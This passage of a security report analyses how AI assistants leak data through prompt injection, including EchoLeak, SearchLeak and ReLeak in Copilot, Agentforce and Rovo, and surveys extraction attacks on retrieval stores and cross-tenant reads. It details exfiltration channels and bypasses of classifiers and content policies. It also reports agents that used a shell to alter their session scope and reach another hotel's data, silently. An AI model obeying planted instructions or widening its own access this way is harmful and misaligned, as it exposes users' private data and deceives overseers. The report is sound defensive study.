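| SearchLeak | an outsider, in a link | login codes, emails, calendar entries, indexed files | two conventional web flaws |
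| CoSnitch | an outsider, in a link | chat history, saved memories, connected mail and file accounts | Copilot's page fetches |

Accounts of EchoLeak differ slightly on what the instruction could reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the exposed data as anything in Copilot's context, while the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes an email that could make Copilot access internal files and send their contents out. These descriptions mean nearly the same thing for a product that searches before it answers, because the search brings the files into the context. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) names chat histories, documents and content from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared company files. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Aim's researchers contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the repair in May,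 dates that are missing from the vulnerability record.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) puts login codes first in its list of what an attacker could steal, ahead of email messages, meeting details and private company files. Services send these short codes as a second proof of identity. A code expires within minutes, but until then it may help someone get into an account that Copilot itself cannot access. Even a calendar entry can be sensitive if the meeting's title names a takeover target.

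### When the user is the attacker

In all three Copilot cases, an outsider wrote the instruction and the data came from an innocent user's account. Researchers who study retrieval stores often use the same name for a different threat, in which the attacker is the user and questions a chatbot to try to copy the collection behind it.

| | Planted text | Extraction by a user |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the instruction | an outsider | the person asking |
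| Who sets it off | an innocent user | the attacker |
| Data in reach | whatever the innocent user can open | the store the chatbot answers from |
| Route out | some outgoing channel | the chatbot's own answer |

Extraction is the easier of the two attacks to stage because, as the last row shows, the data leaves in the reply and the attacker needs no hidden channel. Extraction is a direct injection, but it harms the people whose records are in the store. This makes it an exception to the pattern NVIDIA describes, in which a direct injection mostly affects the person who types it.

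Extraction matters most where permissions are shared. If a store filters passages by user, an employee who extracts everything within reach gets only what they could have opened anyway, though perhaps faster. A clinic, by contrast, may let its public chatbot read 1,000 past consultations so that it can give better answers, on the understanding that it will not recite them. The chatbot is another confused deputy, because it has the authority to read records that the visitor may not, and only the model's behaviour prevents it from disclosing them.

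Deployed chatbots of this kind have leaked files. OpenAI lets its customers build "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and uploaded files. A study called GPTs-Filtor examined 1,331 custom GPTs and found that 618 leaked files, according to *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The 3,645 exposed files included a bank's internal audit records.

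### The two conditions for extraction

He and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send questions and read answers. The attacker doesn't know which model or search method the application uses, has never seen the documents, and cannot add any to the store. For a query to make progress, two conditions must hold:

- the retriever must return documents that the attacker has not yet extracted;
- the model must repeat their contents closely enough to count.

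To extract a document from a retrieval store, an attacker must get the search to retrieve it and the model to repeat it. A model that repeats everything it is given leaks little if every query retrieves the same ten passages, and retrieving new passages does not help if the model does not repeat them. The attacker tries to extract as many different documents as possible within a fixed number of queries.

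The researchers measured closeness with the normalised Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, divided by length. They counted a document as extracted if the distance was at most 0.1, or roughly one edit for every ten characters.

They built 16 test systems, one for each combination of four models, two collections and two settings. One collection held medical questions and answers from the website HealthCareMagic, and the other held emails from the energy company Enron. The operator's instructions told the model not to disclose its documents in only one of the two settings. Each store held 1,000 randomly chosen entries and each query returned ten, so an attacker who never got a repeat would need 100 queries to retrieve them all. The researchers measured recovery after 100 queries and again after 300.

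Their attack, SECRET, worked to some degree on all 16 systems. These are the shares of the medical store that it recovered after 300 queries, next to the best of the five other attacks they tried:

| Model | SECRET, no defence | Best other, no defence | SECRET, told not to disclose | Best other, told not to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 11.1% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.1% | 27.3% | 48.1% | 16.4% |
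| GPT-4o mini | 48.3% | 39.2% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.7% | 44.7% | 49.4% | 17.8% |

A sentence in the operator's instructions stopped most of the older attacks on the three commercial models but had almost no effect on SECRET. An operator who had tested the sentence only against the attacks known at the time would have wrongly concluded that it worked. The researchers also ran SECRET against the models with no retrieval store attached and recovered nothing, which rules out that the models had memorised these public datasets in training.

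The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table is poor evidence of how often a current model would refuse. It is better evidence about the first condition, because the retriever runs the search and returns the same results however often the model refuses.

### ALDEN

Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, retrieved less per query and used more kinds of data. They added a set of synthetic financial documents to the same two sources and tested three main models: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2 with 72 billion, and one they call ChatGPT-4. Each attack had 250 queries, and each query returned three passages.

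In the targeted tests, where the attacker knew the subject of the store and was looking for personal details such as phone numbers, ALDEN obtained between 574 and 711 different passages. On the medical data with Llama 2, it obtained 574, compared with 445 for the best earlier attack. Between 62.0% and 99.5% of its queries leaked at least one personal detail. When the attacker knew nothing about the subject, ALDEN obtained about as many passages from the medical data, between 594 and 688.

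Nobody can convert these counts into shares of a store, because Lyu and colleagues give the size of the source datasets (about 200,000 medical dialogues and 500,000 emails) but not how much of them they indexed. The 574 passages would be about 0.3% of the medical store if it held all 200,000 dialogues, but more than half if it held 1,000.

The paper also reports up to 1,492 leaked passages, counting repeats, in a targeted test where 250 queries returning three passages each could return at most 750. A "leaked chunk" in its tables therefore cannot be the same as a retrieved passage. The comparison between ALDEN and competing methods may still be sound, since all of them had the same number of queries, but the absolute numbers deserve little weight.

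### What the recovery rates depend on

Repeated results are the main reason that 300 queries do not extract all 1,000 entries in a store. If every query in the SECRET tests had returned ten entries at random, 300 queries would have retrieved 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of the store. The best result in the table was 49.4%. Retrieval is far from random because some passages resemble many questions and are returned repeatedly, while others resemble almost none.

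In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks on four collections and calculated the number of different passages retrieved as a percentage of all passages retrieved, counting repeats. The averages ranged from 11.7% to 60.9%, so more than a third of even the most efficient attack's retrievals were repeats. Attackers did worst when documents were cut into overlapping pieces of fixed length, a common practice, partly because neighbouring pieces share text.

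Later attacks waste fewer queries. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) tested five systems with 1,000 documents each and recovered 68.5% to 96.9% of the documents within 1,000 or 2,000 queries. They needed between 208 and 997 queries to recover half of a system's documents. In a comparison at 1,000 queries, the share of documents the search retrieved and the share the model reproduced differed by at most 1.1 percentage points on every system. The model in those tests repeated nearly everything it received, so the attack was limited almost entirely by which documents the search retrieved.

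The 96.9% and 49.4% figures do not show a doubling in a year, because Coşğun and colleagues allowed more queries and used a looser test of success. They counted a document as recovered if its overlap with the extracted text scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words found in both in the same order. An extracted text with many gaps can pass that test but fail the one-in-ten test that He and colleagues used.

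Some studies count a document as covered if useful answers drew on it, even if none of its text was copied. By this measure, *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports that its attack, RAGCrawler, covered 66.8% of a store on average within 1,000 queries. When Coşğun and colleagues ran the same attack, it covered between 38.4% and 84.1% of their stores but reproduced at most 1.0% of the documents. A paraphrase is enough to reveal a diagnosis, though not to reproduce a novel, so whether this counts as a small leak depends on the data.

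The choice of measure also explains why two studies seem to disagree about summaries. He and colleagues had a second model summarise the retrieved documents before the chatbot received them, and SECRET's recovery of near-exact copies fell to zero. The text that SECRET obtained still had a similarity in meaning of 0.911 to the originals, on a scale where 1 is identical. A judging model rated the chatbot's ordinary answers better with summaries than without them only 19.6% of the time. Lyu and colleagues tested a similar defence and found little reduction in leaks.

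Content filters look for dangerous text, so they offer limited protection against these attacks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged none of the SECRET conversations. It blocked 1.2% to 40.8% of SNAPRAG's queries, depending on the system, but the attack still recovered at least 50.7% of every store.

Store size is the largest unknown. He and colleagues chose 1,000 entries because queries cost money, and an attacker would have to pay for them too. At ten entries per query, copying a store of 200,000 would take at least 20,000 queries, and several times that if queries return entries already copied. An operator who limits each account to a few hundred questions a day would slow this down considerably. So the published rates support the claim that a patient user can copy much of a small store, such as one for a clinic or a single product, but they are weak evidence that anyone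 can copy a large one.

An attacker may not need to extract the whole store. Cloning a publisher's archive requires most of it, but leaking even a fraction of a store of private records is harmful. SECRET recovered 34.0% of the medical store from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came to 340 consultations.

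## How the data leaves: images, links, searches and files

A stranger's email can make an assistant retrieve a confidential supply contract, but the stranger may not get to see it. The assistant shows its answer to the employee who asked the question, and that employee was already allowed to read the contract. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes this obstacle in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Only people inside an organisation can use its Copilot, so an outsider who plants an instruction never sees the reply. To steal the data, the outsider also needs an outgoing channel, a route by which text the model writes can reach someone outside the organisation.

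### Willison's three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data through an agent:

- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data to the attacker.

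An application without private data has nothing to leak. A records assistant that reads only its own company's documents is unlikely to encounter instructions from a stranger. If an assistant has private data and reads hostile text but has no outgoing channel, a planted instruction can spoil an answer but can't send the data out. The payroll firm's help desk has all three capabilities: it opens the records of forty clients, reads tickets from anyone, and drafts replies that go to the ticket's author.

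Users can assemble this combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers, and Willison warns that the suppliers can't protect users who do this. A single tool can also provide the whole combination. GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site, could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code, and propose changes that exposed that code.

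The three conditions cover data theft but not some other harms. An instruction that makes the help desk change Maria Keller's bank details needs no outgoing channel, because the damage happens inside the firm's records. How often an attack works also depends on more than these conditions. Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that combines all three, but how easily depends on the model, and the claim may be less true of newer ones. The software around the model determines whether an outgoing channel exists, and a developer can check for one without running an attack.

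People buy assistants to read their private data and incoming mail, so a supplier can't remove access to either without ruining the product. Willison's blog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* therefore describes the channel for sending data out as generally the easiest of the three to remove.

### The outgoing channels

Many of these channels work because a web request to load something from a server can also send data to it. The program sends the server an address, which can include extra text, and the server's owner can read that text in a log even if the server sends nothing useful back. Marketing firms have long used this to learn who opened an email, by including a tiny image with a different address for each recipient.

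**Content the interface loads by itself.** Many chat interfaces display images in the model's answers, and the user's browser requests each image as soon as the answer appears. If the model has written private data into the image's address, the data leaves without a click. ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent product Agentforce that Sasi Levi and Noma Security reported in September 2025, worked this way. An outsider wrote the instruction in a public form for prospective customers. The agent had access to data that included other prospective customers' email addresses, and it sent them out in an image request. Salesforce allowed the page to load images only from listed domains, but one of those domains had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list and added a mechanism to stop its agent from generating links to untrusted domains.

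**Links a person clicks.** The model can put the same kind of address in a link, but the data leaves only if the user clicks it. The instruction that Greshake and colleagues tested on Bing Chat relied on such a link, so the assistant had to persuade the journalist to click.

The term "one-click" covers attacks in which the click does different things. In the Bing Chat test, the click sent the data out, whereas in CoSnitch it delivered the attacker's prompt to Copilot, which then sent the data out by itself. Advice to distrust odd links in an assistant's answers would help against the Bing Chat attack but not against CoSnitch, because the user had clicked before Copilot gave any answer.

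**Web requests by the assistant.** An assistant that can open web pages can send data in the address of a page it requests. Anthropic limited this in its Claude chat product by restricting the page-opening tool to addresses that the user had typed or Claude's search tool had returned. Software enforces this rule, so it holds even when the model follows a malicious instruction. But the tool also accepted links on pages it had already fetched, so anyone who controlled such a page could add to the addresses Claude was able to visit. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul used this gap. Paul put an instruction on a website that led Claude to take the user's name, home city and employer from its memory of earlier conversations and send them out in page requests. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

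A search query also sends text out of the organisation. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram reported that a document with a hidden instruction could make the agents in Notion, a shared workspace product, send out a team's private data through their web search tool. An administrator might well allow an assistant to search but not to send email, assuming that searching only brings information in.

**Files and messages the assistant writes.** The most direct way to leak data is to email it to the attacker, so many products ask the user to approve outgoing mail. Microsoft let Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks, email its own user without approval. In May 2026 Willison reported that these emails could still leak files, because displaying them could trigger requests to outside sites. Even a message to someone entitled to the data can therefore leak it, if the software that displays the message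 makes such requests.

**Code the assistant runs** can send data anywhere that its sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in, allows. Suppliers either block all network traffic from the sandbox or allow only a short list of destinations. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, had such a list by default. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that an outsider could receive files through one of the listed destinations, an Anthropic service where outsiders can also have accounts.

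The Salesforce and Claude Cowork cases had a similar weakness. The supplier assumes that data is safe if it goes to a site on the permitted list, but an attacker may register a listed domain after it expires or be a customer of a large service on the list.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the best record of how these channels develop, because researchers have repeatedly found ways to get data out of it since 2025. EchoLeak, the earliest major case, began with an email from an outsider to an employee. The employee did not have to open the email, but Copilot's search had to select it as relevant to a later question. Aim's researchers therefore wrote it to match a range of common office topics.

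The instruction was to provide the most sensitive information in Copilot's context. According to Ravia, that context included the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation.

The researchers had to get past several Microsoft controls. Microsoft used classifiers, programs trained to recognise injected instructions, to keep emails containing them away from the model. The researchers' email read like ordinary instructions to its human recipient, and the classifiers let it through. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of realistic training examples. Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter did not recognise every way of writing a link. That gap alone let the researchers steal data if the employee clicked a link.

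They then replaced the link with an image, which the browser would request without a click. Microsoft's content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load material from, left out the attacker's server but included several of Microsoft's own services. Some of these would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint service did this only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker, but a Teams service required no action by the employee, which made the attack zero-click. The browser sent its request to Microsoft, and Microsoft's server passed the data on to the attacker.

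Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer, and a citation to the researchers' email might have alerted the employee. The email got Copilot to leave that citation out.

Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack before Microsoft fixed the service. Aim knew of no affected customers, and according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

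Aim called EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The two descriptions are compatible. Researchers had already hidden data in web addresses many times, but Ravia points out that in earlier demonstrations the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious document, or the attacker could take only limited data. This difference matters a lot to a company trying to protect itself, because warning employees to be careful about which documents they give an assistant doesn't help when the attack arrives by email.

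Ravia also proposed calling the central failure an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted input makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another form of the confused deputy. Ravia argues that a more specific name helps people build more specific defences. For instance, programmers developed a targeted protection against stack overflows once they had distinguished them from other memory errors.

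Ravia says that an email from outside should not be able to relate to data from inside the organisation. An assistant that followed this rule in a mailbox could not use internal payment records to answer a supplier's question about an invoice. Participant-aware access control has the same drawback.

### SearchLeak

In June 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which affected the enterprise search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. As in CoSnitch, an outsider put the instruction inside a link to Microsoft's real website, and Copilot ran it when an employee clicked the link. Varonis had already found that this method worked on the consumer edition, in an attack called Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked on the enterprise product.

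The injection would not have moved any data without two ordinary web flaws, of types that security researchers knew about long before language models.

One was a race condition, an error that depends on which of two events happens first. Microsoft converted any page markup in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested any image in the answer by the time Microsoft's software neutralised the markup.

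The other was a server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets someone else's server to send a request of the outsider's choosing. The content security policy still stopped the browser from loading images from an attacker's site, but it allowed Bing. A Bing image-search feature would fetch an outside image to analyse it, so the request to the attacker's site came from Bing's servers, where the browser's policy did not apply.

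Varonis says all three parts were necessary. Without the injection, the attacker could not have put an image in the answer; without the race condition, Microsoft's software would have neutralised the image; and without Bing, the browser would have blocked it. The team responsible for any one of these components could therefore have stopped the attack, but no team could have seen the whole danger by examining only its own component.

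In Varonis's demonstration, SearchLeak sent the attacker only the title of an email. A title can still expose a login code, because services often put these codes in the subject line. Varonis gives an example in which the attacker's log shows a security code. The attack could potentially reach everything the employee could open, though Varonis did not demonstrate the theft of a whole mailbox.

Microsoft patched the chain and, as with EchoLeak, its record lists no exploitation. Varonis advised security teams to look for permitted sites that fetch outside addresses on request, since data could leave through any of them. It also advised treating an answer as untrusted from the first word the browser displays.

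### ReLeak

On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attack chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by Cato AI Labs. The same team found EchoLeak when it was part of Aim Security, which Cato Networks, a network security company, bought in September 2025.

All three chains started as EchoLeak had and differed only in how the data got out. An outsider sent an email containing an instruction, and the employee didn't open it. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instruction. The data at risk was again any confidential information Copilot could access with the employee's permissions.

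In one attack chain, the employee's browser automatically loaded an image, and Bing's servers passed the data to an outside site. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), notes that the chain resembles SearchLeak, an earlier attack that required a click. Microsoft could have fixed SearchLeak by repairing any one of its three parts, so that fix may not have changed anything about Bing.

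Another chain used files. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents, and the instruction made it save one containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and this processing sent the data out. In Cato's tests, this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. An employee reading the whole chat would therefore not have seen the leak.

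The remaining chain used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. Microsoft promises in its documentation that the interpreter's sandbox has no network traffic in either direction, but the researchers broke that isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. In one respect this was the most serious of the three failures, because an administrator who had read the documentation would have had good reason to rule out this route. Microsoft also offers the code interpreter in other products for building agents, but Antipov reports no confirmation that the flaw affected them.

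According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on September 17, the generated files on November 11 and the image route on November 15. The code interpreter fix took at most 50 days, and the image route fix took at least 87. Customers again had nothing to install. When it published, Cato knew of no attacks or affected customers.

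Under the researchers' direction, AI agents helped to find the flaws by generating test scenarios, analysing Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempts. Copilot evidently refused some of the time, so ReLeak doesn't show that every planted instruction worked. It does show that a determined tester could use refusals to work out what to try next, and attackers could use the same method.

Faisal quotes Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the three chains, and Microsoft considered all three worth fixing.

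### Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. Its assistant, Rovo, works across both. Researchers disclosed two separate problems with Rovo in August 2026, and only one is known to be fixed.

An organisation can switch off Rovo's web search, but PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that data could still leak because Rovo kept a tool that could contact outside sites. This problem is unresolved. In the demonstration, the user uploaded a file containing a hidden instruction written by an outsider. Rovo then sent data out through web requests without asking anyone for approval. The attack could reach everything Rovo could access for that user, including Jira tasks, Confluence documents and connected services. A user who reopened the conversation later saw normal-looking suggestions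 and no trace of the leak.

The administrator in this case had tried to remove the outgoing channel, as Willison recommends. The setting was named for web search, but security depended on controlling every tool that could send requests to outside sites, and web search wasn't the only one. An administrator can't discover this from a settings page. Somebody has to list every tool and test whether it can still reach an outside server when the setting is off.

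PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on May 23. According to PromptArmor, Atlassian thanked it and opened a case but then did not answer follow-up messages for more than two months, so PromptArmor published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News (2026) found no update to that report as of August 8.

RovoBlast, which Varonis published on August 7, has been fixed. Like SearchLeak, it started when a signed-in user clicked a link containing an outsider's prompt. Rovo then ran the prompt, found information the user could access and sent it out in a web request. One demonstration took a private API key, a credential that lets software use a service, from Confluence. The attack could have reached many other services, because Atlassian's catalogue offers connections to more than 50 platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian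 AI Assistant* lists Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace among them.

Atlassian fixed the link problem on July 8. According to The Hacker News, neither disclosure says whether the fix also affected instructions hidden in files and other content. A customer who read only that Atlassian had fixed a data leak in Rovo could easily have concluded that both problems were fixed.

### What the repairs left in place

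The five attack chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot used three types of channel, and in all five, Microsoft's own systems sent the final request to the attacker.

| Chain | Click needed | Class of channel | What contacted the attacker's server | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | no | image the browser loads | a Teams service | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | yes | image the browser loads | Bing's servers | by June 4, 2026 |
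| ReLeak, code | no | code the assistant runs | the code interpreter | September 17, 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | no | file the assistant writes | background file processing | November 11, 2026 |
| ReLeak, images | no | image the browser loads | Bing's servers | November 15, 2026 |

This is why customers could do so little. A company can monitor traffic leaving its own network, but in these attacks its employees' browsers contacted only Microsoft. The data then went from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's, where the customer has no equipment to monitor it.

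It also shows that a list of permitted sites protects data only if none of those sites will forward it. The browser's policy checks only the next server to receive the request. Bing was a legitimate recipient for a picture search, but it then sent the address, with the private data in it, to whichever server the address named.

Willison observed in 2025 that vendors had promptly fixed almost all such flaws, usually by closing the outgoing channel. Closing a channel does not depend on the model's judgment. It is also faster than retraining a model, and an engineer can test whether a particular route is closed.

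But each repair blocks only the routes that somebody has thought of. EchoLeak and ReLeak both began with an outsider's email that Copilot retrieved and obeyed, even though Microsoft had changed its protections between the two attacks. Microsoft had also given Copilot the ability to write files and run code, which provided two of ReLeak's three routes for sending data out. The other recurring way in, a link that contains a prompt, worked in Copilot's consumer edition, then in its enterprise search, and also in Rovo, another company's product.

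These cases are weaker evidence about the model itself. They show that planted text could still control Copilot in the summer of 2026, but not how often it did or whether the rate had fallen since 2025. Even if Copilot had followed nine in ten such instructions in 2025 and only one in a hundred in 2026, a patient team of researchers would still have found working attacks in both years and published similar reports.

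Blocking routes one by one also cannot prevent every harm, however many routes are blocked. OpenAI offers a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that restricts outgoing requests, but says on its help page that planted instructions can still affect the accuracy of an answer. Some products are also built to send text to strangers. The payroll firm could ban images and links from its help desk's replies, switch off web access and run no code, but the assistant's reply to the new ticket would still go to whoever wrote the ticket, and could carry data with it.

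## How an assistant can be led to read another customer's data

Shared services usually keep their tenants' data apart in three steps. When the payroll clerk at the bakery chain opens the page for March wages, the page's code sends a request that names the bakery chain. The service checks that the clerk's account may access that tenant, then filters the database query to return only the bakery chain's rows. Baig and colleagues call this parameter-mediated authorisation, because the caller supplies the tenant as a parameter, a value sent with the request.

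If the clerk edits the request to name the haulage company, the service rejects it. But an account with access to many tenants passes the service's access check for any of them. That was safe enough while the program's own code chose the tenant.

### When the model writes the tenant's name

In the help-desk assistant, the model fills in the parameter. The support worker asks what the new ticket is about, and the model writes a tool call for a client's pay records. Its choice of client depends on everything in the context window, including the stranger's ticket. If an instruction in the ticket gets the model to name the haulage company, the service's check passes as designed, because the company is one of the support worker's forty clients, and the service returns the records. This is a cross-tenant read, a request made for one tenant that returns another tenant's data.

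Baig and colleagues express the resulting exposure as

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every tenant t in E(p)

Here p is the account, E(p) is its entitlement, Rows(t) is all the data of tenant t, and ⋃ means the sets are combined. Suppose the forty clients have 250 employees each on average, and the bakery chain has 300. The support worker needs at most 300 pay records for the ticket, but a successful injection in the worker's session can reach 10,000. The same injection in the clerk's session could reach only 300.

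Baig and colleagues do not rely on the assistant to spot hostile tickets, because it is a stochastic deputy. A separate detector helps, but the number of hostile tickets it misses grows with traffic. If the payroll firm receives 500 hostile tickets a year and its detector misses 1% of them, the firm should expect five to get through.

To receive the haulage company's records, the stranger still needs an outgoing channel, which here is the assistant's reply to the ticket.

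### The 373-trial experiment

Baig and colleagues tested how much the tool's design matters, using a hotel-management system from Fandaqah, which employs three of the four researchers. They gave an agent an account with access to three hotels and a task at one of them. They counted a leak whenever the agent obtained data from another hotel, and they used the server's log to identify leaks because an agent's description of its own actions may be wrong.

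They compared three versions of the tool:

- a conventional tool, where the agent names a hotel and the server checks the account's entitlement;
- a redesigned tool with no hotel parameter, where the server takes the hotel from the session;
- the conventional tool plus a standing instruction to the agent never to retrieve another hotel's data.

The trials covered eight model configurations from five companies: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, three versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two small open models. Some agents reached the tool through a command line and others through MCP. Three trials were harmless controls. In each of the others, either the user asked in ordinary business language for a comparison with another hotel, the user's message contained an order made to look like a system directive, or the tool returned a guest note with an instruction hidden in it.

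These are the results for the business request:

| Tool | Trials | Trials with another hotel's data | How the agent obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 41 | 26 | through the tool |
| No hotel parameter | 56 | 12 | by changing the session's scope |
| Conventional, with standing instruction | 33 | 0 | – |

With the conventional tool, 26 agents asked for the other hotel's data, and the server supplied it every time. Several agents raised the question of authorisation but fetched the data anyway. GPT-5.6 asked for the data in none of its 15 trials and the other models asked in all of theirs, so the overall leak rate of 63% mostly reflects how many trials each model had.

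The figure of 26 out of 26 measures the software rather than the models. A correct entitlement check accepts every hotel on the account's list, so it would have accepted any number of such requests. Whether these were leaks is also debatable, since a manager who runs three hotels may have a good reason to compare two of them. Baig and colleagues chose the request because nobody can tell from its wording whether it is legitimate, and they conclude that the interface has to settle the question of authority.

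The other two requests are more like the stranger's ticket. With the conventional tool, they led to leaks in 46 of 132 trials, and the server again granted every attempt.

| Model | Order styled as a system directive | Instruction hidden in a guest note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
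| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

Only the guest note is an indirect injection, and it worked in 9 of 66 trials. All nine successes were with Gemini. A company that tested only Claude would have concluded that its conventional tool was safe, and it could have lost that safety by switching suppliers. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed every fake system directive but ignored every guest note, so resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to the other.

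No leaks occurred in 33 trials with the standing instruction, but that total overstates the evidence for it, because 15 of the trials used GPT-5.6, which had refused the business request without any instruction. The other 18 used Claude, which leaked in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none with it. That result is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 18%. Baig and colleagues did not test the instruction on Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini, the two larger models that had followed injected orders.

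### Agents that changed their own scope

The redesigned tool never returned another hotel's data when an agent asked for that hotel by name. But in 12 of the 56 trials with the business request, the agent still got the data. The test system recorded each session's hotel in an ordinary file, and these agents had a shell, a tool for running commands on the computer. They used the shell to switch the session to a different hotel, then called the redesigned tool again. None of them mentioned this in its answer to the user.

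Eleven of the 12 trials were among the 13 run with Gemini, and the other was a GPT-5.4 mini trial. Nobody had told the agents to tamper with the file. Some Claude agents considered tampering with it but decided against it.

Baig and colleagues tested whether the shell made the difference by running Claude with the redesigned tool 15 times with a shell and 15 times without one. Claude did not tamper with its scope in either condition. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the paper lists only 13 trials in which Claude received the business request with this tool. At least 17 of the 30 trials must therefore have used other requests, and no agent tampered with its scope in response to those. The safer conclusion is that an agent cannot change its scope without write access, and that whether it does so with write access depends on the model.

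The tampering was also hard to detect. The first detector flagged sessions that pointed to an unfamiliar file, and it found five of the 12 cases. It missed the other seven because those agents had edited the file they already had. Some agents used a session file from a neighbouring trial, so the log attributed their actions to that trial. An ordinary company could misattribute actions in the same way, because many logs identify a user by the credential presented.

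### Taking the choice away from the model

Baig and colleagues propose a remedy with five parts. No tool accepts a parameter that lets the model widen its access to tenants. The server reads the permitted tenants from a credential that the login system has cryptographically signed, so an agent cannot alter it as the 12 agents altered their files. Software below the tools adds the tenant filter to every query, so a programmer writing a new tool cannot forget it. The filter covers every table in the query. Finally, all results pass through one function that masks contact details and shortens dates of birth to the year.

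The rule about covering every table addresses a leak that can happen without an attacker. Fandaqah's hotels share a guest registry, so a booking at one hotel can point to a guest record that another hotel created. A query that filters the bookings but not the guest records would return names and telephone numbers from other hotels' records. In the worst pair of tables, 15.72% of rows linked one hotel's record to another's. The payroll firm would have the same problem if it kept a single personal record for someone who works part-time for both the bakery chain and the haulage company.

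These five rules guarantee less than the experiment might suggest. Their formal goal is that no request returns data outside the account's entitlement, which for the support worker still covers all forty clients. In the experiment, the protection came from restricting the session to a single hotel. The production design instead filters by all the tenants in the credential, and when a tool needs just one, the agent selects it from those permitted. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that this does not necessarily confine an agent to the tenant intended for a session.

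To protect the haulage company from the stranger's ticket, the payroll firm would have to issue a temporary credential limited to one client each time a support worker opens a ticket. It would also need a reliable way to decide which client that is. The bakery chain's name in the ticket is only the stranger's claim. If the software took the client's name from the ticket, the stranger could choose whose records to expose without any injection.

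### What the isolation costs

A database finds one tenant's rows quickly by using an index. But an entitlement is often a list of tenants, and common ways of checking a row against a protected list make the database read the whole index. On Fandaqah's largest indexed table, such a query took a median of 5.8 seconds. Baig and colleagues rewrote it so that the database could look up each tenant separately, which cut the time to 0.1 seconds, a 57-fold difference. The rewrite helped on only about four fifths of the tables because the rest had no index on the tenant.

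In production, Fandaqah applies the filter in one module of the application, because the faster version requires changes to the main database. This is less secure, since any code that connects to the database without using the module can read every tenant's data. It is also slower. With three tenants, a query took 0.45 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds for a bare tenant filter, and most of the extra time came from a missing index that the company could add. The time jumped from about 1 second to 10 seconds between 10 and 15 tenants, a range that a support worker with forty clients would far exceed.

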